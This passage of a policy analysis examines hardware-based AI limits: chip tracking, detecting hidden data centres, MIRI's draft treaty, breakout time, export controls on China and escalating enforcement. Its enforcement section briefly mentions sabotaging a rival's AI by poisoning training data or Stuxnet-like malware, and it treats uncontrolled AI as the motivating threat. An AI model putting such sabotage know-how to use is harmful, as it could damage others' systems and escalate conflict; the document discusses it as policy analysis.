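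Searching financial records works well for finding ordinary companies' chips, but it could miss the chips that would most concern the parties to an agreement. *The Closing Window* notes that smuggled chips may have no formal records, which would hide them from financial investigators. Tax records would also miss a government's own computers, because governments don't claim deductions for them. States might have many chips in secret military data centres, or buy a stockpile before an agreement starts. Even a country that has counted its chips honestly still has to persuade its rivals that it left none out.

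#### Looking for data centres from outside

Inspectors can also look for buildings that use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat. *How to Catch a GPU* examines how the outward signs of a data centre change as it gets smaller:

| Size, in H100-equivalents | Power | What an observer might see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual for a building of this size |
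| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | About 100 kilowatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning equipment |

A site with 10,000 chips needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, and a cooling tower on a building that small stands out. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above roughly 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A program that classifies satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one.

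*How to Catch a GPU* warns that this threshold rests on a single piece of open research and that intelligence agencies may do better. But nobody in the sample seems to have been hiding. The paper says that if an owner conceals a site, nobody can fully rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though a cluster of 100,000 would be difficult to hide.

The five-year cluster of 8,300 chips from the earlier calculation is slightly below the size that satellites reliably find, so they might miss it. But it would need deliveries, technicians and a power contract for five years, any of which might reveal it.

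### Gathering chips in declared sites

MIRI's draft treaty would reduce the need for searches by moving nearly all AI chips into places where inspectors can watch them. According to the notes on the website If Anyone Builds It, every set of connected chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility.

Large data centres would stay where they are and keep their private owners. Smaller clusters might have to move into a larger building, and their owners would use them over the internet, as cloud customers already do. Each government would first look for chips on its own territory. It could require owners to report them, check sales records, interview technicians who build data centres and send the police if it suspected someone was hiding chips. International inspectors would supervise the search.

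The limit of 16 chips is partly a compromise with what inspectors can find. Sixteen H100s running efficiently at low numerical precision would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, where supervision of training starts under the treaty, and two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where training is banned. MIRI thinks sites with 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find. It is unsure about sites with 1,000 and expects searches to become quite difficult below 100, so enforcing its own limit would be a challenge.

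The notes suggest that the search could happen in stages. Countries might have ten days to declare sites with more than 100,000 chips, then another thirty for those with more than 10,000. Starting with large sites makes sense because they are the most dangerous and take only days or weeks to locate, but it would give the owners of smaller clusters extra time to hide them. MIRI compares the staged approach with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests except underground, where they were hard to detect.

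MIRI considers today's chips too poorly secured for inspectors to monitor remotely, so the only feasible option short of destroying them is to gather them. It estimates that reliable security features would take two to five years to develop. Retrofitting existing chips might then take one or two years if the authorities already knew where the chips were.

*The Closing Window* recommends a cheaper measure that could start now. Governments could limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage them to rent computing power instead. Small companies would keep their access to computing power, and the chips would stay in a few large data centers. The measure would also give the big cloud companies more customers, which conflicts with the aim of keeping the industry open to newcomers.

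### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A chip could also report where it is. In one method, a trusted server sends a random number to the chip, which signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server sending the number, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A slow connection can only make the chip seem farther away than it is. Using several servers narrows the area enough to tell Singapore from Shanghai, but not one warehouse from the next. The check works only if the key stays secret and the chip is online.

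The US Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require checks on the location of exported AI chips. The bill aims to prevent smuggling and would not limit how many chips anyone makes or what anyone trains on them. It allows several methods, including inspections of the buyer's site, written assurances from companies and signals from the chips themselves. According to Infobae, CSET concluded in September that signals were the cheapest method. Infobae also reports that they are the hardest to evade.

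Accounts differ on whether the chip industry considers chip tracking practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. But it has confirmed that Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool it introduced in December 2025, can show which country a customer's chips are in.

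In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who acknowledges having no legal training, criticises the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. The bill lists "periodic" inspections as one acceptable method, but an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips out of the building beforehand. Nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for the same reason. The bill also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to bring in the requirement.

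Support for the bill grew in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) connects this with a scandal over the ties between Nvidia's chief executive and a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with export law.

By early December, the leaders of the relevant committees had reportedly agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package with few changes (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress still had to pass the package, as it has every year for half a century, and the White House could still ask for changes.

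Even if the act passes, it will leave large gaps for anyone who wants to limit AI. The committee's version applies to chips that leave the United States or move within a foreign country, so it wouldn't cover the American data centres where OpenAI and its competitors train their models. It would reveal a diverted chip's location but wouldn't disable the chip. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before they could operate. *The Closing Window* likewise proposes location checks that owners cannot turn off, so that a chip would work only if its location was verified.

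### Breakout time

Knowing where the chips are gives other countries time to react if someone breaks an agreement. The time the violator would need to reach a dangerous AI capability is called breakout time, a term from nuclear diplomacy. The 2015 agreement with Iran, for instance, was meant to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb.

If the dangerous model needs as much training as Astra, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a secret cluster of 8,300 chips would take five years to train it. If a government instead expelled the inspectors and took over declared data centres with a million chips, the same computation would take about fifteen days, though getting so many chips to work together would take a good deal longer in practice. Other countries would notice the takeover immediately, whereas they might never notice the secret cluster, but they might have only weeks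 to respond.

Gathering chips in declared sites therefore makes a violation easier to detect but doesn't slow it down. Only reducing the number of training-capable chips would slow it, which is an argument for retiring such chips during a pause. According to MIRI's notes, concentrating the chips would also make them easier to destroy if a country kept breaking the treaty.

Better training methods shorten breakout time for everyone. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. At 3x, someone with 8,300 chips would finish sooner by waiting about a year and a half for methods to improve and then training for eleven months. That would take about two and a half years in total, instead of five if they started training right away. If a ban on research held improvement to 1.5x a year, the shortest possible total would be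 a little over four years.

Distributed training, in which distant clusters train one model together, is another threat to monitoring. At present, a violator gains most from chips in one building with very fast links between them. If distributed training improved, a hundred small clusters could replace one large one, and each might be small enough to escape monitoring. Companies and smaller groups continue to publish research on this. Governments could respond by lowering the permitted size of unmonitored clusters or limiting their memory, but either change would bring more ordinary owners under supervision.

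A finished model can also shorten breakout time if it is good at AI research, because a small hidden cluster could use it to find better training methods. According to *The Closing Window*, the weights of the leading openly published models take up only about a terabyte. That fits on a drive anyone can buy, so one country might never be able to prove to another that it had deleted every copy.

### What the 2026 reviews consider ready

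The reviews of verification published in 2026 mostly agree about what works, and they consider new chips manageable. *How to Catch a GPU* also expects that inspectors can control chips in declared buildings, since in the worst case they can cut the power. It says the search for hidden sites is the part most likely to fail as smaller clusters become dangerous.

Ansari's review is more cautious about the technology for monitoring. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms by how close engineers are to being able to use them. Five of them would show what chips are doing:

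| Mechanism | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and hardware records | Usable now | They miss chips that owners run themselves |
| Software that recognises training from a cluster's activity | Usable now with cooperative operators | Nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate evasion |
| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Near-term | Customers can divide their work between providers |
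| Power monitoring | Usable now for rough detection | It cannot tell training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation |
| Counters in the chip that measure computation | Needs research and development | No working prototype exists |

The recognition software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but it would still produce many false alarms. If 10 of every 1,000 large jobs were forbidden training runs, and the software were right 95% of the time about both forbidden and permitted jobs, it would catch nine or ten of the forbidden runs and wrongly flag about 50 permitted jobs. About five out of six alarms would be false. Inspectors could follow up about 60 alarms, but they couldn't treat an alarm as proof.

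Counters in the chip would provide better evidence because they would measure the computation directly. Ansari describes a design with thousands of small security blocks that each use up an allowance as the chip works. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. A second design uses one guard processor in a sealed enclosure, which is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure. The cheapest approach would adapt the performance counters that chips already have. Nvidia built these to find faults, so Ansari considers this the weakest option against an owner determined to cheat.

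Ansari argues that these devices do not have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find, as with the seals on nuclear equipment. This standard is sensible for a country that fears being caught, but it would do little to stop one that had already decided to leave the agreement.

#### Checking that chips only run finished models

During a hardwired pause, inspectors would need to confirm that the old training-capable chips were doing only inference until their replacements arrived.

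Article VII of *If Anyone Builds It* lists ways to check that chips are not being used for forbidden training, including resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. The operator would also declare what the chips were computing, and inspectors could rerun some of that work on their own computers to check the results. Inspectors could also slow the links between chips to hinder training. If these measures could not rule out forbidden training, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

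Rerunning a sample can show that the chips did the work the operator declared, but showing that they did nothing else is much harder. If inspectors could account for only 90% of the computation in data centres with a million chips, the rest would equal the full-time work of 100,000 chips. Slow links might make that unaccounted computation useless for training, but inspectors would have to be sure of that. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that no known prototype is yet good enough for its author to be confident that checks on inference would substantially slow training.

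Inspectors might also want to know what people were using inference for, especially if a model could do forbidden AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers software that would scan every prompt and answer for signs of such research. This would be very intrusive for ordinary users. It would also work only on monitored chips, and because inference needs so few chips, it could give high confidence only if almost every relevant cluster were monitored.

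#### Human inspectors and a closing window

An alternative is to rely less on technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments could verify limits now by putting American and Chinese inspectors inside the AI companies. The inspectors would have broad physical access and could read internal messages and work logs. They could also talk to staff and see electricity bills, so it would be difficult to hide a training run that lasts several months.

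This is a persuasive reply to the claim that a slowdown must wait for years of research on chips. The method depends on companies and governments accepting inspectors from a rival country, which they might do if they were frightened enough. But inspectors inside OpenAI would not find someone else's secret cluster, so a search for hidden chips would still be necessary.

Governments that wait for better technology may have more chips to find by the time it arrives. *The Closing Window* rates the loss of control over hardware as difficult to reverse and the spread of better algorithms as almost impossible to reverse, and warns that nobody will know in advance which year is too late. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop reliable monitoring in chips, plus another four years before enough of the world's chips have it. If work began at the start of 2027, enough chips would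 have it between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034.

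## Keeping states and companies inside the limits

Inspectors can report that a country has broken an agreement, but they can't force the country to comply. Whether states and companies keep to a limit depends on what each would gain by breaking it and how the others would respond.

### Two states and a race

Suppose two states each decide whether to accept a limit on AI or keep racing. The scores below are invented. In each pair, the first score is State A's and the second is State B's.

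| | B accepts the limit | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts the limit | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both states like a joint limit best, because AI that escapes control threatens them wherever it was built. But each fears being the only one to stop. If A thinks B will accept with probability p, accepting is worth 3p to A on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. A should accept only if p is above one half. Two governments that both want a limit could race just because neither trusts the other.

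Verification works well in this situation. If A found out early that B was racing, A could resume racing and score close to 1 instead of 0. Accepting would then be worth about 1 + 2p, which is better than racing whenever there is any chance that B will accept.

A limit is harder to maintain if a state would rather win alone than share it, perhaps because the state expects military dominance and isn't very worried about losing control of the AI. Suppose racing alone is worth 4 instead of 2. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other state does, unless cheating provokes a response. If d is the probability that the other state notices in time and resumes racing, cheating is worth 4(1 − d) + d, or 4 − 3d. Keeping the agreement is worth 3, so it is the better choice when d is above one third. If winning alone is worth 10, d has to be above about 78%.

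Verification can raise d, but only if the other state is willing to respond and has time to do so. It doesn't change how much a government wants to win or how dangerous that government thinks AI is. Much of the political disagreement about limits comes from differences in how people score winning the race. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone would score winning far below zero, while someone who expects to control it might score winning at 10.

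AI Frontiers argues that a country would gain less from leading in AI than it seems. Mass unemployment, terrorism or rogue AI agents would harm both the United States and China, whichever country's AI caused them. The leading country would also find it hard to keep its methods secret, since a rival could bribe an AI company's employees or hack its systems. The argument about secrecy is convincing for algorithms, but a rival that steals a training method still needs the chips to use it.

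### Companies have a government above them

AI companies face a similar problem. Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours points out that each week one of them holds back, a rival can release a better model and take its customers, investors and best researchers. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The incentive to race would be even stronger if AI did all the research, because a company that paused for a month could fall several months behind.

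Unlike states, companies have a government that can impose the same rule on all of them, and it can act quickly. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, reports that two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of the US government. Rasser wants options between doing nothing and a shutdown like this one.

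An advantage of a production cap over promises between companies is that no company would have to trust the others to use fewer chips than they could buy. Companies would still compete for the available chips, but they could not all escalate at once.

### Whether a coalition could hold a limit alone

No treaty is likely to include every country. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which drafted the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, argues that it could work anyway if its members controlled advanced chips, the fabs that make them and access to cloud computing. The plan for dealing with countries outside the agreement has five main parts:

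1. Members stop supplying outsiders with AI chips and the machines to make them.
2. They gather their own chips in monitored sites, so that outsiders cannot secretly rent them for training.
3. The chips that outsiders already own gradually wear out and become obsolete.
4. Members forbid their citizens and companies to fund, teach or otherwise help forbidden research anywhere. Researchers who move abroad to continue it risk arrest.
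5. Countries that join get access to the coalition's computing power for approved uses. Those that stay out face bans on the AI services they sell.

The first two parts are strong against most countries. A medium-sized country without advanced fabs could not replace TSMC, ASML and the makers of high-bandwidth memory, and it would struggle to hide a large purchase.

The third part is weaker than it sounds, because training methods improve while chips wear out. If each year an outsider lost a fifth of its chips and its methods became 1.5x as efficient, its effective computing power would grow by 20% a year (0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2) without any new chips. At that rate of chip loss, it would shrink only if efficiency improved by less than 1.25x a year. MIRI acknowledges that better algorithms could cancel out the coalition's advantage, but expects this to take many years in a country with little computing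 power. That may be right for a country with a few hundred chips, but it is much less certain for one that starts with 100,000 or can copy research published elsewhere.

The choice of members matters even more. MIRI says it is vital that countries with very large numbers of AI chips join, and its claim that outsiders could hardly build modern AI hardware assumes a coalition of the United States, China and their close allies. That coalition could probably maintain a limit even if a country such as Brazil rejected it. If China stayed out, the members would have to rely on export controls against a country with its own chip industry and nuclear weapons.

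A coalition without the United States would be weaker still. American companies design most AI chips, and the US government could use trade or military support to pressure Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. These three could in theory halt much of the world's AI chip production by themselves, but they would be very unlikely to do so against American wishes.

### Four years of chip controls against China

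The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment since October 2022. These controls are meant to preserve an American lead rather than to limit AI, but they are the best available test of whether one group of countries can hold back another by restricting its access to hardware.

China can make its own AI chips. Huawei designs them, and the foundry SMIC has made advanced processors for Huawei without EUV machines. SMIC uses older lithography machines and prints the finest patterns in several passes, which raises costs and the risk of defects. China still cannot buy EUV machines, and the leading makers of high-bandwidth memory are all abroad. MIRI describes Chinese efforts to replicate each step of the supply chain as slow.

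Reliable figures for China's output of AI chips are scarce, so the computing power of its AI companies is a better guide to what the controls have achieved. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, gives these estimates:

| Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Computing power of the top American labs compared with Chinese ones | About 16x, even counting what Chinese labs rent abroad |
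| Lead that this advantage alone should produce | About 13 months |
| Part of the lead that China recovers through distillation | About 6.5 months |
| How far Chinese models trail American ones, by public release | About 7 months |

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a better one. The first three estimates come from the think tank IFP and the last from Epoch AI. They are consistent with each other, though IFP had little evidence on the value of distillation. ChinaTalk would add about two months to the American lead, because American companies often wait longer to release their best models.

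The controls explain only part of the 16x advantage, since American companies also spend enormous sums on data centres. But that spending alone would not have kept Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips, so the controls probably account for a good part of the advantage. They have slowed China but not stopped it. A seven-month delay may be valuable to a country that wants to stay ahead, but it does little for someone who wants to prevent dangerous AI from ever being built.

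Recent evidence is more favourable to the controls. Hindustan Times' *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column, mentions a Reuters report that renewed controls on chips and distillation were slowing Chinese progress within weeks. New limits on chip sales are unlikely to work that quickly, because chips already sold keep working, so the measures against distillation are a more likely cause. ChinaTalk cites an early estimate by Anthropic that its safeguards had cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, although Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them.

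#### What a one-sided limit would cost

These estimates also show how far the United States could limit itself before China caught up. A 16x advantage in computing power is four doublings and gives a lead of about 13 months, so each doubling adds a little over three months. If a production cap halved American labs' computing power, their lead would shrink by about three months.

A freeze would do more damage to the American lead over time. If American computing power stayed the same while China's doubled every year, the 16x advantage would disappear in four years. The lead in models could disappear in two, because China already closes half of that gap through distillation. The lead in models might last somewhat longer in practice, since American companies would release fewer new models for China to copy.

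ChinaTalk concludes that restrictions on computing power would reduce the United States' lead by a sizeable part but probably not eliminate it, and that there is therefore a case for the US regulating AI without waiting for China. This is a good argument for a moderate or temporary limit, but not for the US stopping alone for ten years.

### Whether controls build the rival's industry

The usual objection to export controls is that they push China to build its own complete supply chain. Every chip Nvidia cannot sell there is a possible sale for Huawei, which can spend the income on better chips. The *Hindustan Times* column makes a similar argument about rented computing, saying that access to advanced chips in offshore data centres drew Chinese developers' business away from China's own fabs. If so, cutting off this access would send that business back to those fabs.

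Export controls probably do speed up China's own industry by giving it extra demand, but how much depends on the product. Demand for chips can finance a new production line fairly quickly if the machines are available. It does little to replace a missing EUV machine, which took ASML decades to develop. Controls on machines should therefore slow China's industry more than the extra demand speeds it up, at least for some years. Controls on finished chips are more likely to help Chinese chip makers, provided they have the machines to expand.

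China also began trying to make its own chips long before 2022, so selling it more American ones would not necessarily change that policy. Beijing could let its companies buy Nvidia's chips now and keep subsidising domestic fabs. Those sales would immediately add to China's computing power, which a limit on AI is supposed to prevent.

In the long term, the controls reduce the leverage of the countries that impose them. A production limit works best while a few companies in friendly countries control each step. If China built a full supply chain of its own, no coalition could limit world production without China's consent, and inspectors would have to work inside Chinese fabs. This is a reason to seek an agreement while China still depends on imports, although China would have a reason to delay until it can supply itself.

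### From trade measures to force

Under the MIRI agreement, responses to dangerous AI projects would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and finally to seizing or disabling hardware. These measures would apply to both members and non-members.

| Measure | Intended effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on importing AI services | Companies outside the agreement lose customers | A project paid for by a state doesn't need customers |
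| Withholding chips, machines and raw materials | The project cannot grow | The chips it already has keep running |
| Sanctions and visa bans | The whole country pays for the violation | A determined government may accept the cost |
| Cyberattacks | Training fails or produces a faulty model | The target can retaliate in the same way |
| Seizing or destroying hardware | The project stops | The target may treat it as an act of war |

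Trade measures would be enough to keep most countries within the limits, especially those that trade heavily with both the United States and China. These measures might not stop a government that thought it was close to superintelligence, because it could expect to escape the consequences once it succeeded.

MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world deals with countries that pursue forbidden technology. North Korea's example is not encouraging, since the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite crippling sanctions. Saboteurs have repeatedly damaged and delayed Iran's nuclear programme, but this did not settle the dispute. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites during a twelve-day war.

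A strike on Chinese or American data centres would be far more dangerous than that, because both countries could respond with nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers suggests cyberattacks such as poisoning a rival's training data or attacking its graphics processors with malware like Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges. But it warns that retaliatory sabotage between the two countries could escalate into a wider conflict.

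MIRI argues that a superintelligence nobody can control would be worse than a nuclear war. Anyone who agrees, and thinks such an AI is imminent, could reasonably accept some risk of war to prevent it. But the decision to strike would depend on uncertain intelligence about what a secret project was training and how soon it would finish. Most alarms from today's software for recognising training runs would probably be false, and a state could start a war by attacking a climate simulation it had mistaken for a training run.

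The threat of force could also backfire, because a government that expected an attack might bury its data centres or hurry to finish its work. MIRI recognises the related danger that states might abandon the agreement and join the race if they were not sure the others could stop a violator.

Production limits would make the use of force less likely because they take effect before the chips are finished. Withholding memory from a factory is much less provocative than bombing the data centre where the finished chips run. But this works only before the violator has enough chips, so a coalition that waited could have to choose between accepting the violation and risking a war.

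### Where governments and companies stand

By December 2026, many politicians and executives wanted to slow AI down in some way, but few proposed doing it through hardware.

| Who | Limits on models or training | Limits on hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Trump administration | Voluntary commitments by companies | Some export controls on chips for China |
| Beijing | An incident hotline with Washington | Opposes American chip controls |
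| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Mandatory tests, waiting periods and powers to block training | No chips or chipmaking equipment for China |
| Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI | Capability limits agreed between AI companies | None proposed |
| Casar and Sanders | A permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause | None reported |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez | None reported | No new AI computing capacity in the United States |
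| Chip makers | None proposed | Their trade association questions even location tracking |
| MIRI | A ban on large training runs | Monitored production, with no sales to outsiders |
| Hardwired pause researchers | A pause on frontier training | No new training-capable chips |

Only the proposals in the last two rows would restrict what chip factories worldwide make or whom they may supply. Both come from researchers outside government and the industry.

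#### Washington and Beijing

President Trump has argued for lighter rules, warning that China could catch up and that strict rules could slow American progress, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). His administration has nevertheless agreed to a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and asked companies for voluntary safeguards through its White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but neither measure limits how much hardware anyone can build.

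Trump's position on chip makers is friendlier than that of many in Congress. Lau and colleagues report that when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November during the Megaspeed scandal, Trump lobbied the board directly, and it reinstated Huang eleven days later. They also report that Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections. The new majority could tighten chip controls, but many Republicans already support doing so, and controls on exports to China would not limit American production.

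Beijing presents the controls as an attempt to hold China back. On 12 November, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said American spying allegations were a pretext for "imposing a technological blockade", according to a transcript in *Nvidia, China and the Weaponisation of “National Security”* (alimcforever, 2026). She attributed China's progress to independent innovation and openness, and said China was ready to work with the United States on what the two presidents had agreed. China would probably object in the same way to a production limit that looked like another American export control. A limit that also capped American chips would be a different offer, but neither government has proposed one.

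#### Amodei's outline

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants progress slow enough for safety work to keep up. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises his five principles:

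- Companies would have to assess the risks before training, using or releasing a new frontier model.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models and could block dangerous ones.
- Independent evaluators would have nearly the same access as employees.
- Companies would wait about 60–90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor.
- Authorities could stop training or deployment if a model's safeguards did not match its abilities.

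Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. It also plans to test a 14-day waiting period, much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require.

Dario Amodei's hardware proposals are all about China. He wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to the country and cut off its remote access to data centres. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, identifies three chip bills that Amodei supports, including the Chip Security Act. Amodei had called for a slower pace in an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* quotes his comparison with Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. His equivalent of the missile cap is a speed limit on AI that improves itself. A cap on chips would be more like those treaties, because inspectors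 can count chips.

Critics doubt both the plan and Anthropic's commitment to it. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, quoted in Common Dreams, thinks the waiting periods would still let progress accelerate dramatically. Charlie Bullock of LawAI likes many of the proposals, but says the one federal bill Anthropic has backed would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object that nobody can reliably judge a model's future dangers, so companies might carry on much as before, but with official approval. This objection is the strongest of the three, and it is a reason to prefer hardware limits, which do not require officials to judge each model.

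#### OpenAI and the bill to ban superintelligence

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei. They want to keep building smarter AI but limit how far superintelligence exceeds human abilities. The limits would rise as safety methods and people's abilities improved, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Companies would measure a model partly by its perplexity, which shows how well it predicts the next word of a text.

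Altman and Brockman argue that a company that slows down alone cannot know whether its competitors are doing the same. The payoff table shows this problem, but their proposal has no way to solve it. Diario TI notes that the proposal gives governments no specific role and doesn't say who would check that companies keep to the limits or what would happen to those that don't. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's perplexity figures, which come from its internal code.

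Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a law instead. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist, according to Common Dreams. The act would solve the trust problem between American companies, but not the one with China. The American lead might allow a short pause, but a permanent ban would outlast any lead. Sanders also has a bill with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez against new AI computing capacity, which comes closer to a hardware limit.

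#### A surrender of sovereignty?

Some critics reject international limits altogether. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* argues that an agreement with China would be impossible to verify and would therefore slow only the United States. It compares such a deal with the Paris climate agreement, in which the US promised early cuts while China could let its emissions rise until about 2030. It also objects to letting an international committee decide how fast technology may advance.

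The worry about verification is reasonable for limits on models, because an authoritarian government could hide a research team or mislead inspectors. It applies less to chip production, because most advanced chips still come from factories outside China, where inspectors would not need Beijing's permission. AI Frontiers also points out that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. But Dossier's objection will become stronger if China learns to make advanced chips in large numbers.

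The complaint about sovereignty is stronger against MIRI's agreement than against most arms treaties. A country can leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice. Under MIRI's plan, a country that left would have to spend twelve months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters, and other countries could still act against it afterwards if it raced for superintelligence. These terms make sense if leaving could endanger everyone, but a government that accepted them would give up much of its freedom to change its mind.

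A limit could also give too much power to companies. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects in *The Times of Israel* to giving a few powerful labs from one country an exemption from competition law so they can agree on how fast AI should advance. A production cap set by governments would take that decision away from the labs but give a similar power to officials and the countries that make chips.
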